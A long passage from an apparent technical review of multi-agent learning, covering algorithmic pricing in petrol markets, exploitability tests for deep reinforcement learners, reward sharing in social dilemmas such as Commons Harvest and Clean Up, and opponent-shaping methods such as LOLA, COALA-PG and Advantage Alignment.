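The 2021 version also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted pricing algorithms. This delay is consistent with algorithms gradually learning to avoid competing. Stations in these markets became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Undercutting would then bring little benefit, because the competitor would soon charge the lower price too.

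This evidence does not show that the stations reached a Nash equilibrium. Calvano and colleagues could freeze an agent's strategy and calculate whether its rival had a better response. Doing the same for petrol stations would require access to the software and a reliable model of how many customers each station would win or lose at other prices. Even if the stations did reach an equilibrium, a 40% increase would not identify which one, because by the folk theorem many margins are possible in equilibrium when sellers are patient.

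The researchers also do not know whether competing stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov note that a single supplier could collect data from all its clients and coordinate their prices, in which case the stations would not be independent learners. The 2021 version cites two other ways algorithms can raise prices without learning to punish each other. Companies may compete by choosing pricing rules instead of individual prices, or their algorithms may make similar errors. Under each explanation, margins would rise when all local competitors adopt pricing algorithms, so researchers cannot distinguish between the explanations from margins alone.

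### Newer evidence from real markets

More recent field studies provide less direct evidence about learning. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at companies that had adopted AI pricing. However, companies choose whether to adopt it, and higher markups could come from better forecasts or from charging different customers different prices. The increase is hard to attribute to weaker competition without comparing markets where only some competitors adopted with markets where all did, as the petrol study does.

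*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) examines a petrol market in which an antitrust settlement cut off one company's access to detailed data on its rivals' prices. Competition then weakened, whereas unequal access to data had lowered prices in Keppo and colleagues' simulations. Byrne and colleagues explain that a company that cannot see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own price. Their study does not concern learning algorithms, but it shows that restricting data does not necessarily lower prices.

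Companies have also begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues give Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, as examples. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that these systems were too new to have produced large-scale public data, so the evidence on how language models compete on price still comes almost entirely from simulations.

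## Deep reinforcement learning in many-agent environments

Calvano and colleagues could calculate an exact best response to a fixed pricing strategy because each of their agents could face only 225 situations. Agents in environments such as Commons Harvest use neural networks to respond to a changing map, so researchers cannot check every alternative policy. Instead, they estimate how far the agents are from an equilibrium, either by retraining one agent while the others stay fixed or by swapping among a few existing policies and comparing the rewards.

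### Retraining one agent at a time

In *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, Xu, Jing and Pan (2026) ran the retraining test on a simulated electricity market in which ten generators used PPO to learn how to price their output. After prices and profits had levelled off, the researchers froze the policies and turned off random exploration. They then retrained one generator at a time against the other nine and compared its old and new policies on the same sequence of demand. The largest gain was 1.27% and the average was 0.20%, so the researchers conclude that the market was close to a Nash equilibrium.

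The test's errors are larger than these gains. Six of the ten retrained policies earned less than the policies they replaced, one of them 2.7% less, and the researchers counted these as gains of zero. If retraining can fall 2.7% short of an existing policy, it can also miss a new policy that would raise profits by 1% or 2%. Xu and colleagues measured this kind of error in a simpler market with one learning generator, where they could calculate the highest possible profit. PPO's profits settled 3% to 4% below that maximum with their own method of encoding bids, and 31% to 33% below with three common methods.

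*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) treats the result of a retraining test as a lower bound on exploitability. It trains three replacements, each by a different method, and keeps the best. *NashDreamer* (2026) tested policies for a card game and for Battleship against ten replacements each. Averaging the ten replacements' earnings instead of using the highest lowered every exploitability estimate. For one method, in two of ten training runs, the average replacement earned less than the original policy because the replacements had not trained long enough.

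Large gains from deviating are more conclusive than small ones, since a single profitable deviation proves that the agents are not at an equilibrium. In a two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), new PPO agents succeeded more than 90% of the time against frozen policies trained with independent PPO. This rate should be compared with a baseline, because a new agent would also sometimes succeed against an equilibrium policy.

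### Stable behaviour away from equilibrium

The 20% gains in *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* came from a game in which up to 1,000 agents on a social network repeatedly guess whether a hidden value is 0 or 1. Some agents receive a noisy clue, and all of them see their neighbours' previous guesses. An agent earns 0.1 for a correct guess and loses 0.2 for a wrong one. It also earns up to 0.1 for agreeing with its neighbours and loses up to 0.2 for disagreeing. It can avoid both penalties by waiting. The experimenters varied the weights on correctness and agreement.

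The three retrained agents gained an average of 20% in populations where truth had a high weight. These gains show that the populations were not at an equilibrium, even though the agents' policies had stabilised, but three agents are too few to determine the largest gain.

These gains are surprising because there is little conflict when truth has a high weight. If only truth counts, an agent's reward depends on its own guesses, and its neighbours matter only as sources of information. A replacement in a frozen population therefore faces an ordinary prediction problem, which the original agent had not solved as well as it could. The original may have done worse because the whole population shared one neural network, with an identity number to tell the agents apart, while each replacement had its own. A network that does well on average across hundreds of positions may do poorly in a particular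 one. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from incomplete training.

### Which rewards the test uses

The result of a retraining test can depend on whether it uses an agent's original reward or its reward after sharing. Kalanther and colleagues trained six agents in a game where some collect food and others chase them, then retrained each agent on its own original reward. The largest gain from retraining was 24 for agents first trained with independent PPO and 52 for agents first trained on the group's total reward with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. With their own method, which searches for a function that approximates every agent's incentives, the largest gain was 11.

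A smaller game from the same paper shows why agents trained on the total can look so exploitable.

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1, 1 | 1, 0.5 |
| **A2** | 0.5, 1.75 | 0, 2 |

Agents trained on the total reward choose A2 and B1, which gives the highest total, 2.25. The row agent could then raise its own reward from 0.5 to 1 by switching to A1, so the measured exploitability is 0.5. Independent PPO reaches A1 and B1, which is an equilibrium of the original game but has a total of only 2. A2 and B1 are an equilibrium under the sharing formula whenever s is below 0.6, so the agents trained on the total reached an equilibrium of the game they were trained on. It is unknown whether this was also true of the six-agent game, because the researchers did not repeat the test with the total reward.

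Kalanther and colleagues also trained independent PPO on four variants of the small game in which every equilibrium requires randomisation. In three of them the agents cycled, as theory suggests for simpler gradient learners. In the fourth, which has the same rewards as matching pennies, the agents ended so close to the equilibrium that neither could gain more than 0.011 by deviating.

### Sequential social dilemmas

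Most research on cooperation between deep reinforcement learners uses sequential social dilemmas, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017. These extend games like the prisoner's dilemma over space and time. As *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) explains, a selfish act brings an immediate reward, while its effects on the group take longer to develop. In a commons dilemma, agents can exhaust a shared resource. In a public goods dilemma, someone has to make a sacrifice to provide a resource that everyone can use. Cooperation in these games is a pattern of behaviour that agents must discover, rather than a single action, and they can cooperate to different degrees.

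Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, recount an early result by Perolat and colleagues (2017) in an apple-picking game similar to Commons Harvest. Agents that received a reward of 1 for each apple they ate first harvested inefficiently, then learned to over-harvest until the apples ran out, and later learned more sustainable behaviour. Hughes and colleagues (2018) added inequity aversion, which lowers an agent's reward when rewards are unequal, and this improved cooperation. Baker (2020) had agents share rewards to represent how much they cared about one another, and studied which teams formed.

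Whether agents recovered from collapse in the apple-picking game also depended on the learning algorithm. Caftory and colleagues trained agents with a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table in Q-learning with a neural network, and reproduced the collapse and recovery. With PPO and the same rewards, the agents collapsed and never recovered, even after much longer training and with different settings. They suggest that PPO learns only from recent play, so once every agent over-harvests, the agents no longer experience any benefit from restraint. DQN stores older experience and keeps learning from it.

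Caftory and colleagues call the collapsed state a "tragic equilibrium", but they did not retrain individual agents to check that it is one. The algorithms' results may differ because the game has several equilibria and each algorithm reached a different one, or because at least one algorithm settled somewhere that isn't an equilibrium.

### Measuring the self-interest level by training

Willis and colleagues (2025) estimated s*, the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate, in three multi-agent test games from the Melting Pot collection: Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Externality Mushrooms. In Clean Up, seven agents pick apples while pollution builds up in a river. The apples stop growing when pollution reaches 40%. Cleaning the river helps everyone, but an agent has to stop picking apples to do it.

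Each agent had its own PPO network. Training began with a single agent, and the researchers gradually added others, all of which kept their full rewards. In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven stripped the patches bare. In a larger group, each agent suffers a smaller share of the damage from its own over-picking.

The researchers then lowered s in nine steps, from 0.77 to full sharing at 1/7 in the seven-agent games, and continued training the same agents at each step. Every stage lasted 9,000 episodes of 2,000 time steps. Starting from selfish policies makes cooperation harder to reach, so Willis and colleagues reason that if the agents still learn to cooperate, they would probably do so from other starting points too.

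They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds. The table shows the group's average total reward at the end of each stage near the threshold, with the standard deviation across seeds in brackets.

| Self-interest s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
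| 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

Willis and colleagues estimate that s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. Agents therefore have to give away roughly 70% of their rewards, far more than the 25% needed in the two-agent prisoner's dilemma. The Commons Harvest estimate is close to the threshold of 1/3 in the seven-agent prisoner's dilemma analysed earlier, though that threshold depends on the rewards chosen for the example.

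Sharing also led to a division of labour in Clean Up. In one recorded run without sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left to pick apples, and returned only when the apples stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of them cleaned full time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' rewards.

The benchmark for full cooperation was the best result that training produced at any s, which may be well below the true cooperative outcome. In Commons Harvest, the best groups of seven earned less than one agent had earned alone. Even at full sharing, all seven would have been better off if one had used the policy it learned alone while the other six waited in an empty corner. No agent could achieve this by changing only its own policy, so a retraining test might show little improvement.

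### How firm the thresholds are

The results are quite uncertain because each condition was run with five seeds. In Commons Harvest, the standard deviation at s = 0.46 is larger than the average, which suggests that some groups had recovered while others were collapsing. All five groups had recovered by s = 0.29. Between these values, lower self-interest may mainly have raised the chance of recovery, which would be a more gradual change than the sudden switch in the prisoner's dilemma.

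The estimate also depends on a statistical cut-off. Willis and colleagues took the s with the highest average reward as a reference, then chose the largest s whose average was not significantly lower, counting a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. For Clean Up at s = 0.29, the p-value was 0.06. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimated level would rise to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as for Commons Harvest.

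Small samples can bias this method in either direction. With few seeds, even large differences may not be significant, which tends to make the estimate of s* too high. But the highest average may be partly luck, and using it as the reference makes the other averages look worse, which tends to make the estimate too low. In Clean Up, the reference was 4,613 at s = 0.25, while further sharing gave about 4,300. The average at s = 0.29 was 4,173, only slightly below that.

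Each successive value of s also came later in training. By the end of the stage at s = 0.29, the agents had trained with shared rewards for 45,000 episodes, compared with 36,000 at the end of the previous stage, so some of the recovery could come from the extra training. A control group that stayed at s = 0.33 for another stage would have shown how much.

In a different check, Willis and colleagues took policies from agents that had trained alone, put them together in a group, and trained them at a fixed s. Groups learned to cooperate at the estimated s*, but not when they shared no rewards. Groups with a slightly higher s also learned to cooperate, but more slowly. These groups had an easier starting point because they were not already stuck in selfish behaviour. The measured s* is therefore best understood as the level of sharing that PPO needs to escape a bad start. Less sharing may be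 enough to learn or maintain cooperation from a better start.

### Comparing a few fixed policies

Willis and colleagues examined the agents' incentives more directly with a Schelling diagram, which shows what an agent earns on average by cooperating and by defecting, for each possible number of cooperators among the other agents. The diagram is also a standard tool in *SocialJax* (2025), a set of test environments for sequential social dilemmas. Willis and colleagues used policies from one run without sharing as defectors and policies from one run at s* as cooperators, and measured the rewards in every mixture of the two over 225 episodes.

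In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperator raised the group's total reward, but an agent earned more by defecting however many others cooperated. The cooperative policies are therefore not an equilibrium without sharing, but the selfish policies may not be one either, because some third policy might earn more than both. The result also depends on which training runs supplied the two sets of policies. In Clean Up, for example, the defectors also cleaned the river, and the cooperators differed only in starting to clean at a lower level of pollution.

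A Schelling diagram could provide a second estimate of s*. Suppose that switching from cooperation to defection raises an agent's own reward by g and lowers the combined reward of the others by h. After sharing, the agent prefers to cooperate if

s < h/(h + (n − 1)g).

The s* for those two sets of policies would be the smallest value of this threshold across all numbers of cooperators. In the prisoner's dilemma, g is 1 and h is 3, which gives 3/4 for two agents, as before. Willis and colleagues used their diagrams only to check whether each environment was a social dilemma, so they did not compare this kind of estimate of s* with the one from training.

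### Stuck where every agent would gain by switching

In Externality Mushrooms, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. The table shows the immediate rewards.

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 |

There are also orange mushrooms, which destroy red ones. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

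Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms is the better strategy even for an agent that cares only about its own reward, because eating them makes more grow and the agent receives 0.4 whenever another agent eats one. PPO agents that trained in a group of five from the start did not learn this, because the benefit arrives many steps after the action that caused it, whereas eating a red mushroom gives a reward of 1 immediately. They ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and received little reward. Each of them would have gained by switching alone to the more cooperative policy, so the policies they settled on were not a Nash equilibrium, even of the game without sharing.

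Agents that started alone and gained companions one at a time did learn to eat green mushrooms. A green mushroom gives a reward of 2, split among all the agents present. A lone agent gets 2 for a green mushroom and 1 for a red one, while with two agents the eater gets 1 for either. The agents learned to eat green mushrooms when this benefited them immediately, and they continued as the group grew.

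A retraining test could easily have missed this failure. A replacement agent trained from scratch with PPO among four red-eaters would face the same delayed benefit and would probably learn to eat red too, so measured exploitability would be close to zero. Willis and colleagues detected the problem because they could insert a better policy from another training run into the group.

Sharing rewards did not help in this environment, as the group's total reward fell slightly when s decreased. In the Schelling diagram, the total was highest with one defector and four cooperators. Willis and colleagues conclude that Externality Mushrooms is not a social dilemma by their definition, which requires every additional cooperator to raise the total. But this relies on two sets of policies that PPO happened to find. At full sharing, eating a blue mushroom immediately gives every agent 0.6, compared with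 0.4 for green and 0.2 for red. Blue mushrooms may be less valuable in the long run than these immediate rewards imply, or the agents may have been stuck again.

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) reports other cases in which a profitable deviation also helps the other agent. In a predator–prey game, an agent that starts hunting earns more for itself, and its partner also gets captures without any extra effort. In a game where two agents compete for resources, an agent that moves to a different source leaves the first one to its partner. The baseline learners passed up these opportunities in both games. They did badly because they failed to reach equilibrium, whereas the usual worry is that selfish agents reach equilibrium and do badly as a group.

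### Why full sharing can be harder to learn from

Full sharing gives every agent the right incentive to help the group, but it makes the effects of an agent's own actions harder to detect. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose that an agent's choice affects only its own reward, and that all n agents' rewards also vary randomly, independently and to the same extent. After sharing, the effect of the choice shrinks to a fraction s of its original size, while the agent's reward now includes random variation from everyone else. To detect the effect as reliably as without sharing, the agent needs

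1 + (1 − s)²/((n − 1)s²)

times as many samples. With seven agents, this is 7 times as many at full sharing, but only about twice as many at s = 0.29.

By contrast, without sharing, an agent gets no signal about its effects on other agents' rewards, and this signal becomes clearer as sharing increases. Some intermediate s may therefore be best for learning, even though full sharing aligns the agents' interests perfectly.

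A team reward can also produce "lazy" agents. If an agent's partners are doing well, it receives a high reward whatever it does, and learning may reinforce idleness. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of their own reward protects agents from this. In their runs without gradual changes in s, training at s* gave better results than full sharing in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up. In the staged runs, however, values of s just below s* were not significantly worse. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not measure idleness or credit assignment separately.

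*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) similarly found that drones that learned from individual rewards did better than drones with a shared reward at all five task densities. The advantage was large with six or eight tasks and smaller with ten, when rewards were easier to obtain. The paper attributes the difference to credit assignment, which becomes harder as the number of drones grows. Individual rewards can work well here because a drone that completes its own tasks also advances the mission.

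Rewarding only the agent that performs each step works badly when one agent's contribution leads to a reward only through another's actions. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tested this in a cooking game where one chef must supply ingredients to another. The total reward for intermediate steps stayed the same, and only who received it changed. When the chefs shared this reward, they learned to cooperate. When only the chef who performed each step received it, the final return fell to 0.4, close to zero. The number of useful ingredients supplied fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, because the supplier no longer received any reward for its part in the later steps.

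Full reward sharing does not always cause serious credit assignment problems either. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites two studies of combat games based on StarCraft, in which independent PPO agents shared one network and learned from the team reward alone. These agents performed as well as methods designed to work out each agent's contribution.

Another approach is to keep a collective goal but learn a separate reward for each agent's actions. Caftory and colleagues scored whole episodes of the apple-picking game by a measure such as the total number of apples eaten. They trained a neural network to assign rewards to individual actions so that the sums predicted which of two episodes had the higher score, and then used those rewards to train five PPO agents. The agents avoided the collapse that had occurred when PPO was trained on the original rewards. In one version of the method, the network learned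 to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, without being given the rule for how apples regrow.

When the collective goal was total reward alone, one version of the method made the agents' rewards steadily less equal. Changing the goal to total reward multiplied by a measure of equality corrected this without lowering total reward. Caftory and colleagues did not retrain single agents on either the predicted or the original rewards, so it is unknown whether the cooperative groups were at an equilibrium of either game.

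## Agents that anticipate each other's learning

Independent learners ignore how their actions affect what their partners learn, and therefore how those partners will treat them later. An agent that takes this into account faces a different game, even when the table of rewards is the same. Researchers call this approach opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a cooperative partner.

### Shaping a partner that learns

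In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual rewards (3, 0, 4 and 1), suppose the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability a if the partner cooperated in the previous round, and with probability b if it defected. In the long run, agent 1 cooperates in a fraction p = b + (a − b)q of rounds, so the partner's average reward is

1 − q + 3p = 1 + 3b + (3(a − b) − 1)q.

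The difference a − b measures how strongly agent 1 reciprocates. If it is above 1/3, the partner earns more by cooperating more, so a partner that learns independently will learn to always cooperate. Agent 1 then averages 4 − a per round, so it does best with b = 0 and a just above 1/3. It gets almost 3.67 per round, and the partner gets barely more than 1. This is called extortion, because the partner's best response is to cooperate even though agent 1 takes nearly all the benefit.

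The two policies are not a Nash equilibrium. If the partner's policy were frozen, agent 1 could earn an average reward of 4 by always defecting, and a retraining test would detect that gain. But a partner that kept learning would soon defect too, leaving agent 1 with a reward of 1.

Reward sharing makes the partner easier to shape. If each agent keeps a share s of its reward, the reciprocity needed falls to (4s − 3)/(4s − 1), which is about 0.23 at s = 0.9. Sharing also makes extortion harsher. The partner's original reward can then fall to 0.69, less than mutual defection would give it, because its share of agent 1's reward makes up the difference.

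Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA that builds this foresight into the learning rule. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary gradient step with learning rate η, and it maximises the return it expects after that step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, V₁ and V₂ are the agents' returns, and δ here is agent 1's own learning rate, agent 1 changes θ₁ by

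δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂.

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second multiplies agent 1's influence on the direction of its partner's learning by the benefit agent 1 gets when the partner moves that way. If a, b and q all start at 1/2 in the example above, the first term lowers a and b, both at a rate of 0.5δ. The second raises a and lowers b, both at a rate of 9δη. So when η is above 1/18, agent 1 becomes more likely to cooperate after cooperation and less likely to after defection, which moves it towards tit-for-tat.

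In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of independent learners ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat. LOLA agents also converged to the equilibrium in matching pennies, where independent learners circle it. If x and y are again the agents' distances from equal odds, the anticipation terms add −16ηx to the rate at which x changes and −16ηy to the rate for y, which turns the circle into an inward spiral. Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem doesn't apply to LOLA because it covers only uncoupled rules, and a LOLA agent's rule uses its partner's rewards.

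LOLA's results depend on what each agent assumes about its partner. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) varied η in a prisoner's dilemma while keeping the agents' actual learning rate at 1. With η far below 1, LOLA pairs always defected. Mutual cooperation became more likely as η rose, and was almost certain at around 3. Two LOLA agents also wrongly assume that the other is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and says it can push agents away from stable resting points. Where ordinary learning has stopped, the first term of the update is zero, but the second may not be, because an agent can still benefit from a change in its partner's policy.

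### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trained agents to extort independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When these agents then learned against each other, they moved from extortion to cooperation, which their earlier training gave no obvious reason to expect.

The earlier example shows why. Extortion gives the partner an incentive to cooperate, so when both agents extort, both have that incentive. If both agents reciprocate, either one gains by raising its a or b exactly when its partner's reciprocity is above 1/3. Suppose both have a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, so that each cooperates in a sixth of rounds and averages 1.33. If one raises its a to 0.9, its own average rises to 1.35 and its partner's rises to 1.59.

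Mixed groups of learning-aware agents and independent learners learned to cooperate, but agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents discover the value of reciprocity by watching others learn from it. In the mixed group, constant defection by everyone is no longer a Nash equilibrium, because a learning-aware agent can gain by teaching the independent learners to cooperate.

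The same account explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's current policy, so a short look-ahead combines both kinds of experience. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA agents look many steps ahead, the modeled partner's policy ended up far from the real partner's. The agents then tried to extort each other and earned little.

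Meulemans and colleagues' own algorithm, COALA-PG, doesn't need the partner's parameters or learning rule. The partner plays B games in parallel, updates its policy, and repeats this many times. The learning-aware agent remembers all the earlier games and updates only at the end of the whole sequence. Its gradient is the expected value of

Σ ∇log π(action | history) · (G_now + G_later)/B,

where the sum covers every action it took in every game. G_now is its reward from the rest of the current game, and G_later is its total reward from all B parallel games after the partner's next update. An independent learner would count only G_now. The later games all count because one action slightly changes the partner's update, and that update affects every game that follows.

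The researchers tested the algorithm with recurrent networks that had to work out from past play what kind of partner they faced. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents extorted independent learners and cooperated with one another. An older method that gave too much weight to the current game led the whole group to defect. In a two-player version of Clean Up, where agents can also temporarily freeze each other, COALA-PG agents attacked less, divided the cleaning more fairly and earned more than agents trained with the other methods.

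Shaping can also help both agents directly. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) changed a prisoner's dilemma so that one language-model agent did best under mutual cooperation while its partner still gained by defecting. In the single-round equilibrium, the first agent cooperates and the second defects. When the first agent learned to shape the second, every run reached mutual cooperation.

### Advantage Alignment

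Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce opponent shaping to a small change in ordinary policy gradient. An agent's advantage at time t, written A¹ₜ, is how much better the actions just taken are for it than its average prospects in that state. The partner's advantage is A²ₜ. Policy gradient makes an action more likely in proportion to A¹ₜ, and Advantage Alignment replaces this with

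A¹ₜ + βγ · (discounted sum of the agent's own advantages so far) · A²ₜ.

The constant β sets how strongly the agent tries to shape its partner. The added term affects the probability of an action as follows.

| The agent's experience so far | Action helps the partner | Action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

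The rule rewards partners that have treated the agent well and punishes those that have not. It relies on the partner tending to choose actions with higher returns, so that changing those returns changes its behaviour. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, also built from products of the two agents' advantages.

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a close approximation of tit-for-tat in 16-round prisoner's dilemmas. In the Coin Game, two agents on a small grid each gain 1 for picking up any coin and lose 3 when the other takes a coin of their colour. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and with a partner that always cooperated, and a partner that always defected could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also report state-of-the-art results in Commons Harvest. But in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*,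 Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce published methods for a tournament and left out Advantage Alignment because it failed their checks.

Duque and colleagues also prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium, which avoids the problem with LOLA's fixed points. This includes bad equilibria, so the term doesn't help a pair of agents leave permanent mutual defection once they have settled there.

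### Inferring a partner during play

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show that agents can learn to cooperate without a special shaping rule. They trained recurrent networks on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple partners with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents weren't told which kind of partner they had.

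Because the simple partners varied so much, the agents learned to identify a partner's strategy within a game and respond to it. This in-context learning changes an agent's behaviour without changing its network's weights, and it makes the agent vulnerable to extortion within a single game. Other agents then learn, through slower updates to their weights, to extort it. As in the earlier work, mutual extortion led to cooperation.

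A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, reached cooperation in this way. So did a new method that predicts how the game will continue and favours actions with better predicted outcomes. Both types of agent defected when Weis and colleagues removed the simple partners or told the agents whom they were facing. The mechanism was less reliable when two A2C agents that had already learned extortion trained only against each other. They first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection.

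Weis and colleagues relate their predictive agents to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own model of the world, and that model is correct about everything that happens. The model may still be wrong about what would follow from actions the agent never takes, which makes this a much weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium. For example, two unconditional cooperators would qualify if each wrongly believed that defecting would lower its own reward.

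Lee and colleagues trained the learning rule itself. In their method, DUOS, a network reads an agent's experience after each 20-round match and adjusts how likely the agent is to cooperate after each outcome. The network has no access to the partner's policy or rewards. Over 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma against DUOS, independent learners went from cooperating in about half of rounds to 92.9%, while DUOS ended at 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy, the learners cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS's final policy alone therefore doesn't explain their cooperation, which came from the way its policy changed over time.

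Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of rounds by the end. Copies played each other in 40% of the training, and in those games the researchers credited both with the average of their two returns, which is full reward sharing. The result is therefore not evidence that selfish training leads to cooperation.

### Equilibrium between learning rules

Learning awareness makes sense in the meta-game, where each designer chooses a learning rule for its agent. Let W₁(L₁, L₂) be everything the first designer's agent earns, including during learning, when the agents use rules L₁ and L₂. The pair is an equilibrium between learning rules if

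W₁(L₁, L₂) ≥ W₁(L, L₂) for every alternative rule L,

and the same holds for the second designer. Foerster and colleagues credit Brafman and Tennenholtz with an early version of this idea, the "efficient learning equilibrium".

The prisoner's dilemma gives a simple example. Suppose that two independent learners end up defecting, a learning-aware agent fully extorts an independent learner, and two learning-aware agents cooperate. The long-run average rewards for each pairing are then as follows.

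| | Independent | Learning-aware |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 1, 1 | 1, 3.67 |
| **Learning-aware** | 3.67, 1 | 3, 3 |

An agent does better with learning awareness whichever rule the other agent uses, so in the only equilibrium both agents are learning-aware and cooperate. Foerster and colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiments. Each player gained by switching from independent learning to LOLA, but gained nothing more by using a more elaborate gradient rule against LOLA.

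Nash equilibrium therefore still applies to learning agents, but through their learning rules rather than their current policies. Applied this way, it can explain why an agent passes up a gain that a retraining test would reveal, if taking that gain would teach its partner to defect. The prediction for the prisoner's dilemma also changes from defection to cooperation.

But the new prediction depends on which rules the designers can choose. Suppose one designer can commit to extortion and never adjust. If a learning-aware partner gives in, the extortioner gets 3.67 instead of 3, so mutual learning awareness is no longer an equilibrium. If the partner doesn't give in, both do badly. Similarly, in the game of chicken in Lee and colleagues' tournament, two rival methods didn't swerve and neither did DUOS, so they mostly crashed.

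Lee and colleagues also came close to testing for this kind of equilibrium. They trained opponents to earn as much as possible over DUOS's whole learning lifetime, then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, this training reduced DUOS's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. DUOS was still not at an equilibrium, since an agent that always chose heads or tails with equal odds would have an exploitability of zero.

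Even a perfect test would leave many candidate learning rules. A learning rule can respond to everything a partner has done, so choosing one is like choosing a strategy for a very long repeated game. By the folk theorem, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium in such a game, so designers who choose separately may pick rules from different equilibria.

### When agents favour different outcomes

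This problem does not show up in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is the obvious choice for both agents. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies games with several good outcomes that favour different agents. One is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers.

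| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are strict equilibria. Bach gives the highest total reward, Stravinsky gives equal rewards, and alternating between them gives the highest product of average rewards (3 times 1.5). Each choice follows a reasonable principle, and Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles normative disagreement.

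The disagreement may not appear between agents that trained together, because they have already settled on one of these conventions. Researchers can reveal it through cross-play, in which they repeat the training several times and pair agents from different runs. Cross-play and retraining measure different things. A pair that always chooses Bach and a pair that always chooses Stravinsky both have zero exploitability, but an agent from the first pair and one from the second earn nothing together.

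In an earlier draft of this work, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues report the results of 40 training runs. They tested LOLA and a form of tit-for-tat that first learns a policy maximising a chosen measure of group welfare, then punishes partners that deviate from it. One version of this tit-for-tat maximised the total reward, and the other also penalised inequality.

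| Agents | Average rewards, same run | Average rewards, different runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both LOLA | 2.69, 1.34 | 1.30, 0.70 |
| Both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both penalise inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

In Bach or Stravinsky, LOLA agents lost half their combined reward when paired with agents from other training runs. Different runs had settled on Bach, Stravinsky or alternating between them, and LOLA provides no way to specify which outcome agents learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated. The tit-for-tat agents had almost no trouble coordinating with partners that shared their principle, but never coordinated with partners that had a different one.

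The published paper adds a grid game in which the agents can collect some coins only together, which benefits one agent more, and either agent can take certain other coins alone. Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0, for failed cooperation, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the two principles. Pairs of agents from different runs scored 0.82 if both maximised the total reward and 0.95 if both penalised inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which principle. The low score probably arises when the agent that gains less from the shared coins takes extra coins to even out the rewards, and its partner mistakes this for defection and punishes it.

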